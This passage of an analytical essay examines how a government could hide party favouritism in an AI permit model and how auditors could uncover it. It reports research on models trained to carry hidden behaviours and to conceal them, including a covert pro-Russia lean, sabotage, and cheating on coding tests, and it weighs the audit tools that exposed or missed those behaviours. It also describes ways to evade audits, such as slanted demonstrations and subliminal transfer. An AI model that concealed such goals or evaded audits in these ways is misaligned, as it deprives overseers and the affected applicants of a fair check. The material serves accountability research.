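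Independent research is less favorable to the tools. Sprick reports that models tested on LawBench, a legal AI benchmark, predicted criminal sentences well but did much worse at citing or applying the right article of law. Faxin's results are not available. *类案检索技术研究综述*, a Chinese survey of systems that search for similar cases, found most platforms at an early stage and lacking stable, explainable algorithms.

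Their influence on judges is even less clear. Earlier research discussed in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) found that most Chinese judges said past cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, although some relied heavily on the cases they retrieved. Studies elsewhere also have mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, cites a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving such advice. In another study, judges followed an American risk score for defendants awaiting trial 70% of the time, though they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

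The Supreme People's Court insists that AI only assists and that judges remain responsible. Benjamin Liebman, interviewed by Wang in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, expected AI to identify unusual decisions and to help most with routine cases, where judges need help least. He also warned that AI shifts power to whoever writes the algorithm, and that China lacks the independent media and civil society that could check the results.

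### Looking up a precedent or training on it

A model can be given past decisions in two ways. One is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant decisions each time a new file arrives. The software usually converts every case into a list of numbers that represents its content, finds the cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new file, and puts their text in the model's prompt alongside the file. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes adding a step in which a person or model selects the precedents that apply from the search results.

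The other route is to train the model on past decisions so that it no longer needs access to them. *Case Law Grounding* treats ordinary training on human-labelled examples as another way to base decisions on cases.

Retrieving precedents is much easier to inspect than training on them, provided the office logs which ones the model receives. An investigator can read those precedents, then replace one and run the file again to test whether it affected the decision. Deleting a case from the collection also takes effect the same day, so the model no longer retrieves it.

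The search can still conceal a preference. The ruler's collection in the permit office contained 100 party-backed files, of which 80 were approvals, and 100 others, of which 30 were approvals. Suppose the software retrieves five precedents per application. If its similarity measure includes the association supporting the project, a party-backed applicant will get four approvals on average among those precedents, and anyone else will get one or two. If the measure ignores the association, both will draw from the same mixture, in which 55% of the files are approvals, and neither will be favored. An auditor could not tell which happens by reading the collection alone, but could find out by changing the association's name on a test file and checking which precedents appear.

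A trained model contains no log of precedents for an investigator to read. The investigator could train the model again without the suspect cases and compare the two versions, but would need the rest of the data, the original settings and a lot of computing power. Removing a case from the official collection would not change a model already trained on it.

An office can combine the routes by using a model that was trained on past cases and also looks up others. The model might then lean one way because of its training, even if the precedents in the prompt were balanced. Running it on the same files without precedents would help separate the two effects.

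### Case-based alignment

Some researchers recommend using cases to teach AI systems to respect human values. In *Case Repositories* (2023), an early proposal, people collect difficult situations and judge what the AI should do in each, and the system uses those judgments to handle new situations. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this approach with training on people's preferences between answers and with constitutional AI, which relies on written principles.

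Supporters of using cases say people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle. Members of a permit committee might argue for weeks about what fairness requires, yet all accept that an applicant who forgot one page should get a few days to send it. A detailed case also gives the model more guidance than an instruction to be fair. Supporters also hope that many such agreements would reflect a wider range of views than principles written by one company or approved by a majority.

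These are good reasons to use cases, but the first would also suit the ruler. If the committee never has to agree on a principle, nobody has to write one down. A panel member who wants to help the party can then vote for the same examples as colleagues who just like clear files. Whether the repository represents many views depends on who chooses the situations and who judges them. In the Chinese system, one court makes the final choice of cases.

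### Comparing the selection with the full record

Selectors who steer by leaving cases out make no false statement that a critic can point to. They can say they wanted clear facts and good reasoning, or that they had room for only two cases on the issue. A critic who finds a missing judgment then has to argue that it was as good as the ones they chose.

But publishing a selection also gives critics something definite to check. In the permit office's full archive, officers had approved half the borderline applications in each group. A panel looking for well-reasoned files might happen to favour approvals, but it would struggle to explain why 80% of the party-backed files it picked were approvals, compared with 30% of the others. Someone with the archive could see the difference by counting.

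The comparison fails if the office also deletes files from the archive. Suppose the archive held 500 approvals and 500 refusals for each group. Deleting 375 refusals of party-backed applicants would raise that group's approval rate to 80%, and deleting 286 approvals of other applicants would lower theirs to 30%. The ruler's collection would then look like a fair sample of the archive. Liebman and colleagues' findings don't suggest that Chinese officials removed judgments for this purpose, but removals for other reasons also make the remaining record less reliable for comparison.

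Gaps can leave traces. Chinese courts number their cases in sequence within each division, and Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, describe how researchers use the surviving numbers to estimate the original total. Statisticians in the Second World War did the same with the serial numbers of captured German tanks. If *k* judgments remain and the highest case number among them is *m*, the standard estimate is

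*m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1.

For example, if 40 judgments remain and the highest number is 800, the court probably handled about 819 cases, and 95% of them are missing from the site. The method assumes that the surviving numbers are spread roughly at random through the sequence. When tested against 110 known totals, it had a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. The researchers estimate that courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases between 2013 and 2018, so the record was incomplete even before the cuts.

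This method can show how many judgments are missing, but not who won those cases. To find that out, an investigator needs a copy made before the deletions, like the one Liebman and colleagues kept, or access to the courts' own files. The Supreme People's Court has been building an internal database meant to hold judgments from all four levels of court. Officials with access to it could compare the published judgments with the omitted ones, even where the public no longer can.

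## AuditBench and the search for hidden behaviours

If the permit office has deleted its archive of past decisions, an investigator may have only the trained model to examine. To test how much an investigator can learn that way, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours and measured how often an automated investigator could name it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. None of the models makes official decisions, but this preference is close to an unstated priority because the model favours one side without saying so.

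### How the team hid the behaviours

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours they added, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one version of PRISM-4 gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

The team instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which people had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way, so they learned from descriptions of their own behaviour. A permit model trained on past decisions would be more like the first group, which saw only examples of the behaviour.

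The team also trained the models not to reveal their hidden behaviours when asked, since a model that does so makes a poor test. They used a milder method for half of the models and a stronger one for the rest. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two levels of concealment produced 56 models, all of which still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

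### An investigator with ten guesses

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, working as an agent. It was told that PRISM-4 had a planted behaviour and asked to find it. It questioned PRISM-4, kept a log and wrote up possible answers. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to choose its ten best guesses. Another model then judged whether any of them described the real behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

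Every investigator could hold ordinary conversations with PRISM-4 and add to its system prompt. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time. Four of these were black-box tools, which need no view of the model's internal workings:

- **Prefilling.** The investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there.
- **User sampling.** The model writes the next message from the user instead of an answer.
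- **Text completion.** The model continues a piece of raw text, such as the opening of a letter, outside any conversation.
- **Petri.** This existing auditing program puts the model through 106 prepared scenarios and gives the investigator summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre results.

The white-box tools read or change the model's internal activity. Steering adds a pattern to that activity as the model answers, such as one associated with honest answers. Sparse autoencoders break the activity into features, such as a topic, with readable labels. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict from its activity partway through the calculation. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the first one's activity in ordinary language.

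The team also built "scaffolded" versions of the first three black-box tools. In these, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once, runs them all and returns the results to the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
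| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals, which is encouraging for outside auditors. But if a ministry gave auditors only a chat window, they still could not use text completion or prefilling.

The scoring was generous because the investigator knew there was something to find and needed only one correct guess in ten. If an auditor accused the permit office of ten things and nine were wrong, the ministry could easily dismiss the report.

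Every AuditBench model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Suppose one permit model in ten favours the ruling party, and an audit catches half of those but also flags one in ten of the others. Among 100 models, it would flag five that favour the party and nine that do not. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that did include benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging two benign ones. However, the sabotage models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and sabotage is easier to notice than favouring a party in borderline cases.

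### Why demonstrations were harder to trace

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded most often (51.3%) with models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, and least often (22.2%) with models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. In that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

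Scaffolded text completion was the best tool overall because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of such models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. The suite contains equal numbers of models trained on documents and on demonstrations, so the tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models.

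A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can easily produce another one, which may describe the behaviour. A model trained on demonstrations had no such description in its training data. A ruler who avoids describing a priority just to keep it out of writing would therefore also deprive investigators of the evidence that AuditBench's best tool was best at finding.

Before the team trained the models not to confess, all the document-trained models confessed often, but most of those trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably. Someone training a permit model on slanted decisions might therefore not need to do anything more to keep it from disclosing the slant.

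The two groups trained on different amounts of text in different formats, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole difference. The team produced the demonstrations by describing the behaviour to a Claude model and telling it to act accordingly. A ruler's staff who copied this method would have to put the priority in writing for the model that generated the examples. They could avoid that by selecting real decisions from an archive.

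### Russia, regulation and favoured users

According to a post about the project by Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary prompting often failed to bring out the preference for Russia, and the investigator could not identify a behaviour it never saw. An auditor who asks about recipes or programming will probably learn nothing about a model's views on foreign policy. Even on the right subject, one answer sympathetic to Moscow might pass for a defensible opinion, so the auditor would have to compare answers about several countries in similar disputes. Sheshadri and colleagues used this behaviour and five others to adjust their tools before the main test, so the tools may have had a slight advantage in detecting it.

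Another political behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when a user discussed specific legislation. Among document-trained models with the milder concealment training, ordinary conversation exposed it in one of 16 investigations. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight by revealing features related to AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15.

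The model that praised Anthropic's researchers most closely resembles an office that favours its allies. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But when scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages as a user, the model often introduced itself as someone from Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to be from Anthropic too, and compared the answers with those given to people from other companies. Among models with the milder concealment training, the investigator found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 investigations of models trained on documents and 14 of 16 investigations of models trained on demonstrations.

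An investigator could try the same thing at the permit office by having the model write applications instead of deciding them. If the same few local associations kept appearing as supporters, the investigator could swap them for others in test files and compare the decisions. But party-run associations might appear often even without favouritism, because they support many projects. The clue might also be weaker than in AuditBench. Half of the training conversations there demonstrated the hidden behaviour, but a far smaller share was enough in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues.

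### When the investigator had the evidence and still failed

Some tools produced useful evidence when the team tested them alone but did little to raise the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Investigators with this plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. With prefilling, the investigator often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have used anyway.

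Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether PRISM-4 wanted to preserve itself. Petri's scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, which have little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The summaries did help with a model that deferred to users who were wrong, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. For a model that cared unusually strongly about animal welfare, successful attempts fell from 60 to 37 when the investigator had the summaries.

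Steering towards honesty was worse, because models often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor who made the permit model more likely to confess might hear that it took bribes, hated foreigners and favoured the party, with no way of telling which confession was true.

The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

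Testing a suspicion is usually easier than forming one. Suppose the permit office's files mention 300 local associations, and an auditor tests each for favouritism at the common 5% significance threshold. Even if the model favours none of them, chance alone will make about 15 seem favoured. An auditor who has heard that the party runs four of the 300 can test only those four and trust the results much more.

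Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that questioning models with a narrow loyalty to one politician failed to expose it unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and mostly failed even then. Reading the training data did expose the loyalty. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden objective in a model, using methods that included analysing its training data. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The AuditBench investigator had no training data to read, so its results may understate what an auditor with fuller access could do. Whether an auditor could get that access depends partly on the law.

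Claude Haiku 4.5 was also far from the strongest model available by autumn 2026. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Training a model to admit things

An auditor can also change the model before questioning it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

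They then gave the model a second objective alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep that objective secret. While booking travel for visitors, for example, it had to use only American Airlines, although other flights were much cheaper. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had any hidden goals.

The researchers measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases caught):

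F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Training on small factual errors led the model to disclose much more serious secrets. The retrained model's F1 score averaged 0.98 across four tasks, while the original, which never admitted to a hidden objective, scored 0. For comparison, an auditor who correctly accuses 19 of 20 models with a secret objective and accuses no others has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of about 0.97. The retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, and the original revealed none.

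This method would work very well for exposing a secret system prompt. If the ministry had told the permit model to favour party members and deny doing so, the method might well recover the instruction. But every hidden objective in the experiment was a written instruction in the model's context. Li and colleagues point out that the method elicits what the model has been told to do, whether or not it succeeded in doing it. A model that learned favouritism from past decisions has no such text to disclose, and may be unable to describe the pattern even when it answers honestly. Honesty about instructions may therefore not extend to habits learned in training.

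### How quickly a model learns a suspected habit

Another method avoids asking the model about itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of its adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to display it openly with fewer changes than a model that doesn't. Their measure is

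behaviour after training a share of the weights ÷ behaviour after training all of them.

They tried this on an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it could not have. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that triggered the false claims, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues allowed 5% of the adjustable weights to change, the measure was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

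The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the Qwen model that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to build them. The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's safety checks and urged it to release new models quickly. They chose AuditBench models that displayed their hidden behaviour relatively clearly, and the one that preferred Russia was not among the seven.

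An auditor at the permit office could write 200 decisions that openly favour party members and 200 that openly favour an unrelated group, for example applicants with even house numbers. If the model learned the first habit much more readily, the auditor would have reason to investigate further. But political favouritism might be easier for models to learn in general, because human writing contains so many examples of it. The auditor would therefore need to repeat the test on a similar model that the office had not trained.

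The method's advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviour. But the auditor still has to suspect favouritism to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If the permit office fine-tuned a publicly available model, an auditor could download the original and compare the two. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Julian Minder and his co-workers gave an AI agent the differences between a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and that the agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison can reveal the subject even when the model is processing unrelated text, because narrow training may leave a trace of it in the model's activity on any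 text.

The trace does not always appear. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied a version of this comparison to models trained to make biased medical decisions, which are more like permit decisions than most of AuditBench's behaviours are. They trained a small Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions so that a patient's description would change its answer. One version favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose aggressive treatment for younger patients, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients. Like a plain list of approvals and refusals, the training examples gave answers without reasons.

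The researchers averaged the differences in activity between the biased and original models over 10,000 passages from the web, translated the result into words and counted how many related to the bias. On a scale where 1 means the comparison reveals nothing relevant, every version trained only on the medical examples scored at least 0.989. An auditor relying on this test alone would have missed all three biases.

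An automated auditor that could question the models had uneven success. Wang and colleagues first gave it ten of the model's biased answers. It was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. It tended to do better when the models used the bias more openly in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. The auditor could read the bias directly when a model cited the patient's race as its reason for a lower dose, but had to notice a pattern in the answers when the model gave an ordinary medical reason. An auditor would also have to notice such a pattern in a permit model that always cites a missing page.

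Comparing decisions is more direct than comparing internal activity. An auditor could give the original and fine-tuned models the same pairs of applications, identical except for the association named. If only the fine-tuned model treated the two applications in a pair differently, the office's training would be the likely cause, and the ministry could no longer blame the company that built the original. The test again depends on knowing that associations might matter, and it is impossible if the vendor doesn't share the original model.

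### Whether the test models resemble real ones

All these success rates come from test models, and a badly made one can give misleading results. Wang and colleagues object that researchers usually check whether a test model has the intended behaviour but not whether the training has damaged it in other ways. They count AuditBench among the projects that reported only on the intended behaviour.

Wang and colleagues' re-examination of other test models supports the concern. One set had been trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. These original models had learned only to answer yes or no, and when one was asked to explain a decision, it gave no reasons, which an auditor could mistake for secrecy. The researchers retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored much of their general ability. The models that recovered most also tended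 to be those whose rules became easier to find with the logit lens.

The AuditBench team found a flaw of this kind in its first set of models. Some finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts the team checked, almost always in models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where some of the answers marked as good were really messages from users. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the success rates given here come from the retrained models. They also tested three of the retrained models for broader damage and found that these kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions. That partly answers the criticism, though the test covered only three of 56 models.

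Any remaining flaws could push the results either way, because a damaged model may conceal its behaviour by accident or give it away through odd answers. In the medical experiment, models with a racial bias tended to reveal more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias tended to reveal less when they had kept more of their conversational skill. These are correlations, and they point in different directions, so nobody can simply adjust AuditBench's 35.5% up or down to get a figure for a real government's model.

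### Diffuse leanings and planted preferences

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that came from many influences might be spread more widely. This matters for political leanings, which can come from web text, raters' preferences and a company's own examples all at once.

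The argument is persuasive for white-box tools but may be backwards for ordinary questioning. A lean that affects answers about taxes, crime and schools gives an auditor many chances to notice it, just as the AuditBench investigator reliably identified flattery because it appeared often. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers, a standard set of political questions was enough to measure the shift. Such a survey would not detect a preference for four associations in borderline permit files.

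Diffuse leanings also tend to have a weaker effect on any one decision, so an auditor needs more files to detect them. At the permit office's approval rates of 90% for party-backed applicants and 50% for others, an auditor would need about 17 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If a general sympathy for the party raised approvals from 50% to 55%, the auditor would need about 1,560 in each group.

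The auditor would then have to explain what was wrong, and a diffuse lean may be hard to describe precisely. AuditBench's instructions allow for a behaviour that is always present, but they rule out vague or overly broad descriptions. The auditor would also have no neutral model for comparison, since the original model will have leanings too. Sheshadri and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They had not removed Llama's existing quirks, so their investigator could report a genuine fault and receive no credit for it.

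The two could also occur together, if the party's slanted decisions gave the permit model a mild general sympathy for the party as well as a strong preference for its associations. An auditor who began with a political questionnaire would find the sympathy first. The ministry could readily admit to that, since most models lean one way or another, and offer to retrain the model on balanced opinions. The preference for the associations might survive the retraining, and the auditor might have ended the audit without finding it.

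## Proving intent from training records and decisions

If an audit did find the permit model's preference for party-run associations, the ministry's best defence would be that nobody intended it. To answer that defence, an investigator needs evidence about people as well as the model. American discrimination law is a useful guide because its courts have spent decades distinguishing unequal results from an intent to produce them.

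### Masking and two kinds of discrimination

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines what happens when employers let software learn from past data whom to hire. Much of the article concerns accidental discrimination, which can occur when the software copies biased managers or treats a postcode as a stand-in for race. But a prejudiced employer can also cause the same problems on purpose, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. The employer picks skewed examples or a convenient definition of a good worker so that the software discriminates as the employer wants.

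All of the ruler's methods in the permit office are masking in this sense, whether the staff choose slanted demonstrations, a complaints target or a collection of precedents. No single decision reveals them. According to a review of the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, discrimination law and data mining both concern how overall patterns emerge from individual acts.

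In US law, disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as race, and generally requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one protected group more than others. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on workplace discrimination, an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending it. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job, but still loses if it refused an equally good alternative that would have done less harm.

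Masking is disparate treatment even when the software looks neutral. A worker who cannot prove the hidden intent may still win on disparate impact, but the federal government has weakened that fallback. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its rules applying disparate impact to organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

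Title VII does not prohibit discrimination based on political affiliation. In the United States, a critic refused a permit would probably rely on the Constitution, and an unequal effect is rarely enough to prove a constitutional violation. In 1979 the Supreme Court explained that officials must have chosen a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A ministry that kept its complaints target after learning that the target hurt critics could claim that it cared about complaints and kept the target in spite of the harm.

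### Testing decisions from outside

Nobody has to open the model to find out whether party members do better. Suppose an investigator checks the permit office's decisions against a leaked membership list and finds 500 members and 500 comparable applicants who don't belong to the party. The office approved 350 of the members (70%) and 300 of the others (60%). If membership made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's approval rate would be 65%, and the standard error of the gap between the groups would be

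√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.030.

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about once in 1,100 samples. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is reason to doubt that chance was responsible.

The office would pass another American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 60 ÷ 70, or 86%. The four-fifths rule concerns the size of the gap, whereas the standard error helps an investigator judge whether the gap is due to chance. A ruler who kept the favouritism modest could pass the four-fifths test and still fail the standard-error test once enough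 decisions had accumulated.

The result depends on the two groups being comparable. Imagine that the office approves 80% of complete files and 40% of incomplete ones, whoever submits them. If 75% of party members' files are complete and only 50% of the others' are, the office will approve 70% of members' files and 60% of the others' without favouring the party. To rule this out, the investigator would have to compare files that match in completeness, site, type of building and anything else that legitimately affects a decision.

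Pairs of applications that are identical except for the association named avoid the problem. In an invented test of 500 pairs, the model approves only the application naming the party's association in 60 pairs, approves only the other application in 10, and treats both the same in the remaining 430. The gap is again ten percentage points. If the association made no difference, the 70 pairs with mixed results should split about evenly, and the standard error of the difference between the two counts would be √70, or about 8.4. The actual difference is 50, about six standard errors. Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same gap because it removes the other differences between applications.

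The investigator needs the model the office actually used, and a ministry could hand over one that shows less favouritism. Rerunning a few hundred logged applications would help check this, since the real model should reproduce most of the office's decisions. The investigator should also keep the comparison of real outcomes, because it includes the effect of the officials who sign the permits, who might correct the model's favouritism or add their own.

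Neither comparison shows that anybody wanted the gap, though in rare cases a pattern of outcomes is stark enough to prove intent by itself. In the 1880s San Francisco required laundries in wooden buildings to get the city supervisors' permission. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants while letting 80 people who were not Chinese run laundries under similar conditions. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court could find no reason for this except hostility to the applicants' race and nationality. A gap between approval rates of 70% and 60% could have many other causes, and the people responsible for an AI administrator could also blame its training data, an explanation the San Francisco supervisors didn't have.

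### What training records could show

When the pattern is less stark, American courts look at the circumstances. In 1977 the Supreme Court considered why Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. It listed several kinds of evidence that could reveal an official purpose, including the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. The developer failed to prove a racial purpose, but someone examining the permit office's files could look for the same kinds of evidence.

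Comparing versions of a dataset can reveal a departure from procedure. Suppose one version of the training set has 10,000 past decisions and the next, made a week after an election, has 9,400. The engineers wrote that they removed files with missing pages. An investigator checks the older version and finds 1,500 files with missing pages, of which the engineers removed only 600. Of those 600, 570 were refusals of party-backed applicants. Missing pages can't fully explain the removals, so somebody must have used a second criterion without writing it down.

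Raters use labelling guidelines to decide which decisions to mark as good. An instruction to value "established community partners" is vague, but its worked examples might all feature party-run associations. The corrections supervisors sent back to raters would be even more useful, because they would show which reading of the phrase the supervisors enforced. The sample answers xAI gave its raters were similarly revealing when Business Insider investigated Grok's training.

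The code that calculates the reward could contain equally specific evidence. For the complaints target, it would need a list of the associations whose complaints count. If an opposition group registered an association in March and an engineer excluded it from the list in April, the version history would show the date and the engineer's name. A message from the ministry the day before would help explain the exclusion.

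Messages and witnesses matter most because the technical records usually lead to an engineer, not to the ruler. The engineer may know only that a contractor asked for "cleaner data", and the contractor may have been guessing at what the minister wanted. Investigators have to question each person in this chain. Because an engineer has a motive to blame a superior, investigators should also check the testimony against dated records and interview the engineers separately. Historians of Nazi Germany likewise relied on several kinds of evidence to establish Hitler's responsibility without a written order.

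The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that someone who gives an AI model a hidden loyalty to a person or organisation has to interfere with the training process from outside, which leaves traces in logs, data and commit history (the record of who changed which file). A loyalty that arises by accident involves no such interference. As an example, the essay cites Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which auditors found a model's hidden objective through its training data.

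This is encouraging for a company worried about a disloyal employee, because the company controls the systems the employee would have to tamper with. In the permit office, the ruler's ministry controls those systems. It can decide what to log and how long to keep the logs, and the slanted dataset may be the official one. Missing logs would be suspicious if the law required the ministry to keep them, but many offices keep poor records for ordinary reasons.

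The essay also warns that accidental loyalties, if they are common, will make deliberate ones easier to pass off as accidents. It treats a loyalty as weaker evidence of intent the more prominent its object is in the training data. A ruler dominates the country's newspapers, so a model's general bias in the ruler's favour would prove little. Four neighbourhood associations barely appear in them, so a preference for exactly those four would be much harder to explain as an accident of pretraining. The ministry would have to blame its archive of old decisions instead, and the investigator could then examine that archive.

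One proposal for American employment law would ease victims' burden of proving intent by treating an employer's failure to audit and correct an automated hiring system as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. If the same rule applied to permits, a ruler would no longer gain an advantage by leaving the model untested to avoid creating incriminating test cases. However, the rule would also catch offices that were merely careless. A finding of intent under it might therefore justify compensating refused applicants, but it would be weak evidence that the ruler had wanted them refused.

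### When the training data looks clean

Subliminal learning is a reason for caution before clearing the office, even if an investigator obtains the complete training set and finds no slanted decisions in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an experiment in which they prompted one model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then generated unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, it sometimes acquired the trait, although the numbers never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* quotes one student's reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

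The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small models from Alibaba and Google. Broadly, a teacher's outputs carry faint statistical traces of its weights. When a student that starts from the same or a very similar model learns to imitate those outputs, it becomes more like the teacher overall, including in ways unrelated to numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

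A ministry could exploit this by prompting one copy of its model to favour the party, having it write thousands of harmless summaries of the building code, and training the permit model on them. A reviewer could read every summary without finding any mention of parties or associations. But a preference for four associations in borderline files is much more complex than an obsession with cats, so the method might well fail to transmit it.

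As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, an investigator would want to know which method the office used. The office may not know if it used an outside service. OpenAI, for example, doesn't publish the details of how its fine-tuning service works.

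Investigators should therefore ask where training data came from as well as what it contains. If a model wrote it, they need that model and its prompt. A prompt telling the model to favour the party would be a written instruction, and stronger evidence of intent than a slanted dataset. Intent is harder to prove if an office trains each new model on the last one's output to save money, because it could pass on an old bias without anyone having chosen to. OpenAI passed on its models' references to goblins in a similar way, though those were visible in the text.

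### What disclosure rules would reveal

Investigators may not have to obtain all this material themselves if the law already requires someone to disclose it. Three sets of rules, two in force and one proposed, have quite different disclosure requirements.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | In force | An overview of the data used to train a general-purpose model | The public |
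| US procurement order and guidance | In force | Documents about a language model's training, testing and use | The federal agency buying it |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | A prominent disclosure of any ideological aims users wouldn't expect | The product's users |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using an official template. They have to name their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. A large state news site would probably appear on that list. But most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues traced was on other websites, and a list of domains would not identify those copies.

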